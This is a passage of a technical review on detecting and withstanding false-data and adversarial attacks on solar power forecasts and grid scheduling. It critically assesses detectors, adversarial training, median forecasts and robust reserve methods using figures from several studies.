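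An attacker has little influence over the first three. Large operators already prepare for big errors. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) is an example from Texas, whose grid has only limited links to its neighbours. Each weekday, ERCOT rates the possible error in its forecasts for two days ahead. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, it rated the possible solar over-forecast as medium, or 1,500 to 3,000 MW. A false forecast that added 1,500 MW would be within that range, unless an ordinary error in the same direction added to it.

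Reserves can shrink as forecasts improve. The 30% reduction in *Getting Brighter* would lower the reserve in the noon example from 400 to 280 MW, and the same false forecast would then leave a gap of 320 MW instead of 200 MW.

Late discovery of the forecast error is the condition an attacker can influence most. The Swiss and German cases show that it can also happen without an attack, when forecasts are stale or companies do not correct their positions.

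Too much solar power, conversely, raises the frequency, and the operator then needs power stations that can reduce their output or neighbouring countries that can take the excess. *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) by Elia, the Belgian transmission operator, identifies sunny weekend afternoons with low demand as critical periods. If Belgium can no longer export and solar output is also well above the forecast, Elia expects "highly challenging conditions". An attacker who lowered the solar forecast on such an afternoon could therefore threaten stability. On most other days, the same false forecast would only waste money.

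## Detecting and replacing false inputs

An operator that discovers a false forecast by 9 a.m. can often correct the schedule by noon. A forecasting company can act earlier by checking the inputs before the model uses them. It then needs to replace the readings it rejects.

### Checks based on physics

Some checks need no machine learning. At night, a program can reject any irradiance or power reading above a small sensor offset. By day, it can calculate the clear-sky irradiance from the sun's position and compare each irradiance reading with that value. It can also compare the reading with the plant's power output, data from neighbouring plants and satellite estimates.

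The 50 MW plant from the archive example has an output in megawatts of 0.05 times the irradiance in watts per square metre. At 10 a.m. a cloudless sky would give an irradiance of 700. The company accepts readings up to 20% higher, or 840, to allow for reflections from clouds. Thin cloud has cut the true irradiance to 420 and the true output to 21 MW. One attacker changes only the irradiance reading, to 900. Another changes the irradiance reading to 600 and the power reading to 30 MW.

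| Check | Irradiance 900, power 21 MW | Irradiance 600, power 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 840 | Fails | Passes |
| Power fits irradiance | Fails (900 implies 45 MW) | Passes |
| Neighbours report 380 to 450 | Fails | Suspicious, but possible under broken cloud |
| Satellite estimate of 430, typical error 100 | Fails | Inconclusive |

The second set of readings overstates output by 9 MW but passes both checks that use only the plant's own data. It differs from the satellite estimate by 170 watts per square metre, or 1.7 times the typical error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one hour in eleven. A lasting gap is easier to detect, because averaging over 20 hours with independent errors reduces the typical error from 100 to about 22 watts per square metre (100/√20). An average gap of 170 would then stand out clearly. Satellite errors can persist for hours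 in some weather, so they are not always independent, and the company would probably need more than 20 hours of data.

The company can compare a new weather forecast with the previous one and with another service's forecast, but a difference does not prove tampering because genuine forecasts also change from one run to the next.

The US Department of Energy's *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* describes a software tool that Brookhaven National Laboratory and four partners, including a New York-area utility, planned to build between October 2015 and September 2021 for $2.283 million. The tool would cover forecasts of demand, fuel prices and generation, including solar and wind. It would detect tampered inputs, estimate their effect on scheduling and propose corrections. The team also planned a trial by friendly attackers and a demonstration in live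 operation. The project description covers only plans, so it does not show how well such a tool works.

### Comparing plants with the substation meter

A check is more reliable if it uses a meter that the attacker can't alter. *Detecting Hidden Attackers in Photovoltaic Systems Using Machine Learning* (Sourav, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a simulated distribution network with 69 buses and four solar plants of 180 to 420 kW. The attacker changed the inverter settings at one, two or all four plants and falsified the readings from those plants so that they looked normal.

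The detector compares the power entering the network at the substation with the total from the meters inside it. If a plant delivers less than it reports, the substation supplies the difference, and the network appears to lose more power than it should. A simple limit on these apparent losses did not work, because errors of up to 1% in each meter made normal and attacked readings overlap.

Sourav and colleagues therefore trained six machine-learning methods on about a month of one-minute data, built from real solar output in Singapore and real household consumption. A fifth of the records contained attacks. The table shows the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, when the four plants ran in different control modes. "Gaps" means that a fifth of the records lacked up to 10% of their meter readings.

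| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Alarms that were real | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 96% | 99% | 83% |
| Complete | With gaps | 81% | 52% | 87% |
| With gaps | With gaps | 92% | 90% | 69% |

The accuracy figures make the detector look better than it is. Only a fifth of the records contained attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 80% of the time. When the data had unexpected gaps, the random forest was barely more accurate than that, and almost half its alarms were false.

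These figures imply false alarms on about 20% of the genuine records. That is also the share with missing readings, so the detector apparently flagged nearly every gap as an attack. The simulation counted a missing reading as zero, which lowered the customers' metered total and raised the apparent losses. Training on data with gaps removed most of the false alarms, but the detector then missed almost a third of the attacks.

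Sourav and colleagues studied inverter settings, not forecasts. The same comparison could still help a forecasting company, because it can reveal that a group of plants is reporting more output than it delivers.

### Recognising small computed changes

Adversarial perturbations are harder to find because they change each reading only slightly. Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, built a detector for them using 15-minute output data from the campus plant in Londrina, Brazil. They trained an LSTM and a TCN on data from December 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on July and August. Both networks forecast the next 15 minutes from the previous 96 readings, which cover one day.

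The detector calculates eleven statistics for each window. Seven are simple: the minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation, and the ratios of the mean and the minimum to the maximum. The other four are entropy, a correlation measure, the Hurst exponent and detrended fluctuation analysis, which describe how irregular the readings are and whether a rise tends to be followed by further rises. The calculation takes about 0.03 seconds.

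A *one-class classifier*, trained only on genuine data, then checks whether the eleven numbers look normal. Santana and colleagues tried two such classifiers. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the genuine training windows and rejects any window outside it. The local outlier factor rejects a window that is much more isolated than its nearest neighbours. When the classifier rejects a window, the forecasting network receives the last window that passed.

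The simulated attacker used the fast gradient sign method with a logistic regression as a substitute model, as in the group's 2020 experiment, but altered only about half the windows. The table shows how much the attack raised the RMSE with and without the local outlier factor. ε is again the size of the change to each reading, in standard deviations.

| ε | TCN, no detector | TCN, with detector | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, with detector |
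|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 227% | 45% | 80% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 128% | 24% | 218% | 54% |
| 0.15 | 711% | 20% | 369% | 58% |
| 0.20 | 962% | 22% | 499% | 57% |

At ε = 0.15, the detector cut the increase in the TCN's error from 711% to 20%, while the support vector machine cut it to 25%. The LSTM benefited less, probably because it relies more on the order of the readings, which a substituted window disrupts. At ε = 0.05, the detector hardly helped the LSTM.

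These percentages start from a very small error, an RMSE of about 1.4 kW without an attack. The data again come from a single inverter, whose share of the plant's rated 300 kW is 50 kW. The attack at ε = 0.15 raised the TCN's error from 2.8% to 23% of that share, and the detector reduced it to 3.3%.

The size of the undefended errors is also doubtful. The TCN's error was larger at ε = 0.05 than at 0.10. *Photovoltaic Generation Forecast in Adversarial Settings* (Santana, 2021), the master's thesis behind the article, gives the same starting errors and test months, but its errors rise steadily with ε. At ε = 0.15, the attack raised the TCN's error by 256% to 361%, depending on which windows the attacker chose, and the detector reduced that increase to 8%. In the 2020 experiment by Santana and colleagues, the strongest attack raised a TCN's 15-minute error by only 18%. The plant and the attack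 method were the same, so the damage seems to depend heavily on how a particular network happened to train.

At ε = 0.20 the TCN's errors were so large that a company comparing its 15-minute forecasts with actual output would notice them within hours, without a detector. The attacked TCN had an RMSE of 14.7 kW, worse than a forecast of zero at all times. Average output in the test months was 5.64 kW and the peak was 34.2 kW, so a forecast of zero would have had an RMSE of at most √(5.64 × 34.2), or 13.9 kW.

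Santana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector against only one attack method. A simpler check might have caught this attack, because the attack formula, as in 2020, does not keep night readings at zero. The article does not compare the detector with a rule that rejects any output at night. Oddly, the two statistics based on the minimum contributed least to detection, although they should reveal altered night readings.

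### What to use instead of a rejected reading

Replacing a rejected window with the last accepted one works well if the replacement is recent. In the Brazilian experiment, it usually was, because attacked and genuine windows alternated or came in short runs. In a live feed, one false reading would stay in the next 96 windows, so the last clean window could be a day old. Under a sustained attack, the model would then forecast this afternoon from yesterday's weather, much as it would under a replay attack.

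In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this by repairing the live data. They tested their scheme on forecasts of electricity demand, using hourly data from American regions, Romania and individual customers, but it has not been tried on solar power.

The detector has to identify false inputs before anyone knows whether the forecast is right, so it splits the past 256 hours in two, forecasts the later part from the earlier part, and compares that forecast with the recorded values. Six small models, or agents, each examine one kind of evidence, such as this comparison or the time of day, and a seventh combines their scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones, trains all seven together.

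Shi and colleagues used two attack methods, one that repeatedly queries the forecasting model to find harmful changes and one that generates realistic-looking anomalies. The best version of the detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. The anomaly detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, never scored above 0.32.

Most of this success seems to come from the evidence rather than the use of several agents. In a separate comparison, an ordinary neural network given the same kinds of evidence had an F1 score of 0.951 and a false alarm rate of 3.4%, compared with 0.965 and 2.2% for the full scheme.

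The attacks were also large, which should make them much easier to detect than those in the Brazilian experiment. Shi and colleagues measured them by relative squared error, which equals 1 when every value in a window is replaced with the window's average. The attacked windows in the American and Romanian data scored between 2.4 and 11.5, so a typical reading had moved by about 1.6 to 3.4 times the window's standard deviation, compared with 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations in the Brazilian experiment.

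The program repairs a rejected window by using a wavelet transform to separate its slow trend from four layers of faster variation. It then shrinks the fast layers until the result is as close as possible to the most similar genuine window in the same customer's history. It keeps the slow trend, so the repaired window still reflects today's conditions.

Repair reduced the error in the inputs by 35% to 83%, but the repaired American and Romanian windows still scored between 1.6 and 1.9, which is worse than a flat line at the true average. Repair also reduced the error in the forecasts by 39% to 89% with one forecasting model and by 9% to 45% with another. A constant bias would probably survive the repair, because it is part of the slow trend that the program keeps. This is a serious weakness in solar forecasting because a steady bias harms the operator's schedule more than random noise does.

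The repair also depends on finding a similar day in the records:

| Conditions | Reduction in input error | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
|---|---|---|
| Same season as the records | 62% | 2% |
| Different season | 43% | 8% |
| Rare events | 29% | 10% |

If no past window is similar enough, the program skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent conditions will continue. During rare events, it did this for 45% of the rejected windows.

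The third part of the scheme is an audit, in which a large language model, Claude Code, reads the logs of grid equipment and reports suspected attacks to a person, citing the log entries that support each one. In 30 days of simulated grid operation, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts, while a set of fixed rules found 11 and raised eight false alerts. The language model had a list of the four possible attack types and labelled examples from a similar simulated grid, which nobody would have for a new kind of attack. It found all seven cases of malicious commands, but only two of the four cases in which an attacker gradually manipulated measurements, the type closest to false data injection.

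### Why most alarms would be false

In these experiments between a tenth and a half of the data contained attacks. On a real grid they would be extremely rare, and that changes what an alarm means. The probability that an alarm is real is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of windows that an attacker has altered, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine windows that it wrongly rejects.

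The full scheme of Shi and colleagues detected 96.2% of false windows and wrongly flagged 2.2% of genuine ones. If half the windows are false, 98% of its alarms are real. A solar plant that checks a new window every 15 minutes would check 35,040 a year. If an attacker altered four of them, a detector with the same rates would probably catch all four but also raise about 770 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. A company with 100 such plants would get about 210 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop investigating them.

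A second check greatly reduces false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If both checks have the same rates and the company acts only when both raise an alarm, false alarms at one plant fall from 770 to 17 a year, and about one alarm in six is real. But unusual weather tends to trigger both checks, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

The Brazilian detector could be worse on this measure. Even at the lowest setting that Santana and colleagues tried, the support vector machine may leave up to a tenth of the genuine training windows outside its boundary. If it rejected a tenth of genuine windows in use, it would raise almost ten false alarms a day. The team set the local outlier factor to treat no more than 0.05% of the training windows as outliers. In the tests, however, it caught more attacks than the support vector machine but had lower precision, which implies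 more false alarms. The training data did not include July or August, which are winter months in Londrina, so the detector may have flagged normal winter data as attacks.

Weather, operator instructions and sensor faults can also cause false alarms. Snow can cover the panels while the irradiance sensor stays clear, so the plant reports bright sun and no power, and both readings are true. A plant also produces less than its irradiance implies when the operator has told it to reduce its output. A dirty sensor, however, does give false readings, though nobody has attacked it.

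Confusing a dirty sensor with an intruder does little harm to the forecast, because the model should not use the false reading in either case. Rejecting a true reading in unusual weather is much more dangerous. Suppose a storm front cuts a plant's output from 40 to 10 MW in 15 minutes, and the detector rejects the new data because it has rarely seen such a drop. The model then forecasts from the sunny readings before the storm and predicts about 30 MW too much, so the detector has caused the kind of error an attacker would want. Santana and colleagues don't report how much their detector raises the forecast error when there is no attack, a figure that any company would need before installing it.

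### Attackers who know the detector

None of these experiments tested an attacker who adjusts the false data until the detector accepts it. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how their defence works, except for its exact settings, but neither of their attack methods was designed to evade it. Their detection scores would probably be lower against an attacker who tried to do so.

Checks for false inputs can fail. In state estimation, for example, an attacker who knows the grid can calculate readings that pass the control room's check. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of attacks on grid measurements, the nonlinearity of the real power flow equations makes such an attack easier to detect, because false readings calculated from the simpler linear model do not fit those equations exactly.

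An attacker may not need to calculate false readings for a solar plant and could instead replay the previous day's real ones. These have the statistics of real data, so they would probably get past a detector like the Brazilian one, which looks at each window on its own. To catch a replay, the company has to compare the readings with the current day's weather, for example using satellite images or readings from neighbouring plants.

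An attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them. If the company investigates only when a plant's irradiance differs from the satellite estimate by more than 200 watts per square metre, an attacker can add 50 at each of 100 plants without raising an alarm at most of them. Averaging the differences across all the plants makes this easier to detect. If the satellite errors are independent and typically 100 at each plant, their average over 100 plants is typically only 10, so a shared shift of 50 is obvious. In practice, one bank of cloud can cause similar errors at many plants, which makes the test less sensitive, but a shift at hundreds of plants, which could matter to the operator, still leaves a pattern in the average. A shift at one plant is easy to hide but does the grid little harm.

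## Making forecasts and schedules less sensitive to false data

Some false data will get past any detector. A forecasting company can limit the damage by training its model to respond less to small false changes. A grid operator can combine forecasts from several sources and schedule power stations so that one wrong forecast does not cause a shortage.

### Training a model on its worst case

*Adversarial training* means training a model on deliberately perturbed inputs paired with the true outputs. Researchers write it as a min-max problem:

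min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is the list of inputs, y the true output, f the model and θ its adjustable parameters. L measures the error, E is the average over the training data, and δ is a perturbation within a chosen limit, such as 1% of each input's range. The inner step finds the δ that makes the current model's error as large as possible. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error. Both steps repeat throughout training, because a perturbation computed against one version of the model may be harmless to the next.

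Adversarial training can make a forecaster less sensitive to false data but slightly less accurate on true data. In the two linear forecasters with 96 power readings, changing each reading by 1 MW can move the forecast by up to 4.8 MW in the one with positive and negative weights, and by up to 0.96 MW in the one with equal weights. If the first forecaster were typically off by 2 MW on true data and the second by 2.5 MW, ordinary training would choose the first. Adversarial training would choose the second because its worst-case error is about 3.5 MW, compared with about 6.8 MW for the first.

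Adversarial training also takes more computing than ordinary training, which calculates the gradient once for each batch of data. The fast gradient sign method adds a second calculation, which roughly doubles the work. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps, the number in Tang's solar attack, takes about 41 times as much work as ordinary training. Shi and colleagues consider this computationally demanding for large forecasting models and warn that the trained model can fit known attacks too closely. A company that buys access to a finished model and cannot change its parameters cannot use adversarial training.

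Studies of wind and demand forecasts found that adversarial training caused a modest loss of accuracy on true data. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich and colleagues used it to retrain their model of Germany's wind power, whose forecasts attackers could control almost completely. The model's score for resisting targeted and semi-targeted attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.10 to above 0.46, while its RMSE on true data rose from 5.2% to 6.2% of capacity. The single-farm models already resisted attacks fairly well, and retraining changed them little. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), adversarial training generally cut the error under attack by more than half and made forecasts from true data 1.0% worse.

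### A sky-image model that lost no accuracy

In *FEMUS-Nowcast*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reported protection without such a drawback. They studied neural networks that estimate a solar system's current output, up to about 30 kW, from a 64 × 64 pixel sky-camera image. The simulated attacker altered images on their way from the camera to the computer. The attacks lasted five minutes each and together covered 30% of the images from ten sunny and ten cloudy test days. The researchers kept the changes small enough that the images still met common standards of visual quality.

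They compared two existing models, SUNSET and a simple neural network, with their own model, FEMUS-Nowcast. They then retrained FEMUS-Nowcast with a fifth of its training images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The table shows the RMSE in kilowatts with true images and under the most harmful attack, the fast gradient sign method at the largest perturbation.

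| Test | SUNSET | Simple network | FEMUS-Nowcast | FEMUS-Nowcast, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, true images | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Sunny, attack | 4.00 | 8.74 | 3.28 | 0.43 |
| Cloudy, true images | 3.32 | 3.20 | 3.04 | 3.05 |
| Cloudy, attack | 6.66 | 16.05 | 7.62 | 2.86 |

For the three ordinarily trained models, the attack multiplied the RMSE by 5 to 16 on sunny days. On cloudy days the RMSE rose by more kilowatts, but it was multiplied by only 2 to 5 because the models were already inaccurate. These averages include the 70% of images that the attacker did not alter. For FEMUS-Nowcast on sunny days, the RMSE on the altered images alone must have been about 6 kW, a fifth of the system's peak.

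Adversarial training removed nearly all of this damage and barely changed the error with true images. The retrained model also withstood two attacks that were not used in training, with an RMSE of no more than 0.54 kW on sunny days and 3.25 kW on cloudy days. Both attacks are closely related to those used in training.

On cloudy days, the retrained model was more accurate under attack than with true images, which is suspicious because an attack should increase the error. The perturbation may reveal information about the true output, since the attack formula uses that output to push the estimate further from it. A model trained on such images can learn to recognise the direction of the push and correct its estimate the opposite way. It would lose this help against an attacker who did not know the true output.

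### Why an earlier solar study found a large loss

Tang applied adversarial training to the irradiance forecasts for Zhejiang. This reduced the RMSE under attack from 94.2 to 63.7 watts per square metre over the seven test days, but raised the RMSE with true data from 22.4 to 56.1 over the whole of 2020.

Adversarial training reduces total squared error only if it removes more error on false inputs than it adds on true ones. These figures suggest that an attacker would have to falsify more than roughly 35% of the inputs for that to happen, assuming the seven-day results under attack hold for the whole year. Real attacks would be far rarer, so the case for such a model depends on large errors costing disproportionately more than small ones, as they do when reserves run out.

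Several differences between the two studies could explain why only one found a loss. Tusher and colleagues left 80% of their training images unaltered, while the formula Tang used counts only the error on perturbed inputs. The kinds of input also differed. A sky image has 12,288 values, and a cloud covers many pixels, so a model can ignore tiny changes in each pixel and still detect the cloud. Tang's model had nine inputs, including the hour of the day. Changing the hour by 1% of its range shifts it by about 14 minutes, and true irradiance can change noticeably in that time, so a model that learns to ignore such a shift loses useful information.

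Tusher and colleagues' test may also have made their model look better than it is. They describe perturbing training data, but their printed algorithm takes the images it perturbs from the test set. This may be a misprint. If the model had trained on the whole test set, its error with true images on cloudy days should have fallen, and it did not. But training on altered copies of some test images could help explain its unusual accuracy under attack.

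The algorithm also creates the altered images once and uses them on every model. The image-quality figures suggest a separate set for each of the three designs, but only one set for FEMUS-Nowcast. The retrained version was therefore probably tested on perturbations computed against the ordinary version. An attacker who computed new perturbations against the retrained version could do more harm.

Projected gradient descent was also weaker than the single-step method in these tests, although it is usually stronger. Tusher and colleagues attribute this to the small perturbations and cite an earlier experiment with the same result. But judging by the image-quality figures, projected gradient descent changed the pixels about 14% less on average, so the attack may not have run long enough to find the worst case. A model's resistance to it in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model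 would resist a stronger attack.

A company can also reduce sensitivity without adversarial training by choosing a different type of model. Chen and colleagues compared models' accuracy on perfect weather data with the error that built up as they added noise. In one region with highly variable weather, the cumulative error was 0.28 for LightGBM, 0.20 for PatchTST and 0.18 for the GRU. PatchTST was often only slightly less accurate on perfect data and much more accurate under noise. These results are evidence about ordinary weather forecast errors, not computed attacks.

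### Changing the weight of each data source

A forecasting model that uses several types of data can also give less weight to the type that looks wrong. Suppose a model gives equal weight to an estimate from sky images and one from past power. If an attacker raises the image-based estimate by 10 MW, the forecast rises by 5 MW. If the model cuts the weight of that estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, the forecast rises by only 1 MW.

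In *Robust Photovoltaic Power Forecasting Against Multi-Modal Adversarial Attack via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to set such weights for each forecast. Their simulated attacker exploited the relationships between the data types and changed the inputs by less than 5%. The attack raised the mean absolute error by 0.207 kW without the defence and by 0.053 kW with it, so the defence prevented about three quarters of the increase.

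This is an experimental result for photovoltaic forecasts under one simulated attack, and it does not guarantee a maximum error. The method should work best when at least one type of data is still accurate. If an attacker falsified every type consistently and by a larger amount, the method would have no reliable source to shift the weight to.

### A mathematical limit on the damage

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derived a limit on how far false inputs can move a forecast. A state-space model summarises past readings in a short list of numbers, called the state, and updates it with each new reading. In the simplest version, with one layer to read the past, one to produce the forecast and no nonlinear steps, the whole model reduces to

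forecast = Hu

where u is the list of past readings and H a table of weights. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A perturbation of size 1 can move the forecast by at most σ, the largest singular value of H, which measures how much H can stretch a list of numbers.

For the linear forecaster with 96 weights of 0.01, σ is √(96 × 0.01²), or about 0.098. Changing every reading by 1 MW is a perturbation of size √96, or about 9.8, so the forecast can move by at most 0.96 MW, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

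The limit also shows that such a model is fragile when it multiplies its state by a factor above 1 at every step. With a factor of 1.05, the effect of one false reading grows 108-fold over 96 steps, while with a factor of 0.95, less than 1% of the effect remains. When Anand and Pappas trained simplified models on an artificial wave, some of the factors were between 1.04 and 1.16, so ordinary training does not reliably prevent this growth. A company could check these factors before using a model.

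The exact limit applies only to the simplified linear model, and it covers the change that false data causes in the forecast, not the forecast's existing error. Anand and Pappas tested full models on electricity use, road traffic, river flow and births, but not on solar power. They also applied adversarial training with an unusual limit on the attacker, allowing changes of any size that did not trigger a detector.

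Accuracy on true data improved for three of the four datasets and got slightly worse for traffic. Anand and Pappas credit reduced overfitting, which supports the idea that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy. But the river flow forecasts became more sensitive to the attack even as they became more accurate. Their average error fell from 10.6 to 7.4 with true data and from 12.1 to 10.1 under attack, so the attack added 1.4 to the error before the retraining and 2.8 afterwards.

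All these methods protect mainly against small perturbations. Shi and colleagues describe a similar limit for randomized smoothing, which averages a model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. Its formal guarantee covers only specific kinds of perturbation, which may not include attacks that unfold over time. Protection against larger but plausible errors, such as a weather file that falsely describes a sunny day, has to come from other data sources or from the operator's schedule.

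### The median of five forecasts

An operator that buys several forecasts can use their median, the middle value in order of size. In the noon example, true solar output is 2,000 MW. Suppose five companies forecast 1,900, 1,960, 2,010, 2,050 and 2,100 MW. The mean is 2,004 MW and the median is 2,010 MW.

An attacker now raises the second forecast by 600 MW, to 2,560 MW. The mean rises to 2,124 MW, but the median rises only to 2,050 MW. Even if the false forecast were 4,000 MW, the full capacity of the grid's panels, the median would still be 2,050 MW, while the mean would be 2,412 MW. With five forecasts, the median stays within the range of the true ones if at most two are false.

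This protection can make the forecast slightly less accurate. If the five forecasts are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's.

The bigger weakness is a shared data source, such as the outside weather data falsified in *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting*. If all five companies use the same false weather feed and each forecast rises by 600 MW, the median also rises by 600 MW, to 2,610 MW. False data can shift the median even if it reaches only three companies. If it raises only the three lowest forecasts by 600 MW each, the median becomes 2,500 MW, which is worse than the mean of 2,364 MW.

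Counting companies therefore overstates the protection, and so can counting weather models. Jascourt and colleagues' report on the Texas project lists six weather models run by the American weather agency NOAA, alongside the European forecasting centre. Using six models from one agency protects against faults in any one model, but perhaps not against a breach of the agency's distribution system. A forecast based on satellite images or live plant output adds more independence, though only for the next few hours.

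### Reserves that grow with uncertainty

A *probabilistic forecast* gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities, for example a 10% chance that solar output will be below 1,700 MW. Jascourt and colleagues produced such forecasts with Bayesian model averaging, which combines many forecasts and gives more weight to those that have been accurate in the past. They also developed methods for using these forecasts in unit commitment and economic dispatch. Because the weights depend on past accuracy, a source that was reliable for a year keeps its high weight on the first day an attacker falsifies its data.

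Disagreement between sources is one sign of uncertainty, so an operator can use it to set the reserve. Suppose the operator in the noon example holds 290 MW plus the difference between the median and the lowest of the five forecasts. With true forecasts, this gives the usual 400 MW. The table shows what happens when some of the forecasts are 600 MW too high.

| False forecasts | Median | Reserve | Reserve left at noon |
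|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010 MW | 400 MW | 390 MW |
| One | 2,050 MW | 440 MW | 390 MW |
| Three, from a shared feed | 2,500 MW | 740 MW | 240 MW |
| All five, from a shared feed | 2,610 MW | 400 MW | 210 MW short |

The reserve grows when the five forecasts disagree, and this extra reserve covers the error when three are false and two are true. If all five are false, they agree as closely as before, so the reserve does not grow and the operator is short of power.

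An attacker could also exploit this rule to waste money. Lowering the second forecast by 600 MW would leave the median at 2,010 MW but raise the reserve to 940 MW. An oversized reserve is much less serious than a shortage, and the operator could cap the reserve or investigate a source whose forecast is far from the others.

The Texas simulations of adaptive reserves covered only ordinary forecast errors, so the method's benefit against false data is inferred from how it works.

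### Scheduling for data that may be false

An operator can also build the possibility of false data into the scheduling calculation. *Stochastic optimisation* finds the schedule with the lowest average cost, and needs to know how likely each error is. *Robust optimisation* prepares for the worst error within a chosen range, which can be expensive because the worst case is so rare. *Distributionally robust optimisation* lies between them. It assumes that the operator knows a few facts about the errors, such as their average and spread, and prepares for the worst probability distribution that fits those facts:

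min over x of { c(x) + max over P of E[ Q(x, ξ) ] }

Here x is the schedule, c(x) is its cost, ξ is the errors in the data, and Q is the cost of correcting the schedule later. P is the probability distribution of the errors, and E is the average under that distribution. As in adversarial training, the inner step finds the worst case and the outer step reduces its effect.

Suppose solar forecast errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 200 MW, and the operator wants no more than a 5% risk that an over-forecast exceeds the reserve. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the operator needs 329 MW of reserve. To meet the same target under every distribution with that average and standard deviation, it needs √19 × 200, or 872 MW. To prepare for the worst possible error, it would need enough reserve to cover all of the forecast solar output.

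In *Cyber-Resilience Enhancement and Protection for Uneconomic Power Dispatch under Cyber-Attacks*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a simulated 30-bus grid with six power stations and two renewable generators. The attacker falsified demand readings, raising some and lowering others so that the total stayed the same. The renewable forecasts had ordinary errors. The first stage set generation and reserves a day ahead, and the second corrected them once the forecast errors appeared.

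| Method | False demand, up to | Day-ahead cost | Expected cost of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores attacks and renewable errors | – | $20,087 | $0 | $20,087 |
| Robust | 5% | $99,699 | $0 | $99,699 |
| Distributionally robust | 5% | $20,718 | $75,000 | $95,718 |
| Distributionally robust | 20% | $24,559 | $125,000 | $149,559 |

At the 5% limit, the distributionally robust schedule cost 4% less than the robust one, and no customers lost power. Load shedding began when the false changes reached 10%.

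The first row cannot be compared fairly with the others because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues do not calculate what that schedule would cost during an attack, so their results do not show how much an operator saves by preparing for one. The day-ahead cost is more informative. At the 5% limit, the protected schedule cost only 3% more than the unprotected one, and it included reserves that the unprotected schedule did not have.

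The method is particularly weak against false solar forecasts because Zhao and colleagues assumed that renewable errors average zero, while an attacker who wants a shortage would always push the forecast up. In the example with 872 MW of reserve, a false feed that adds 600 MW leaves only 272 MW for ordinary errors. The risk of running out could then be as high as 35% instead of 5%. To keep the original guarantee against such a feed, the operator would have to allow for an average error of up to 600 MW and hold 1,472 MW of reserve, even on days without an attack.
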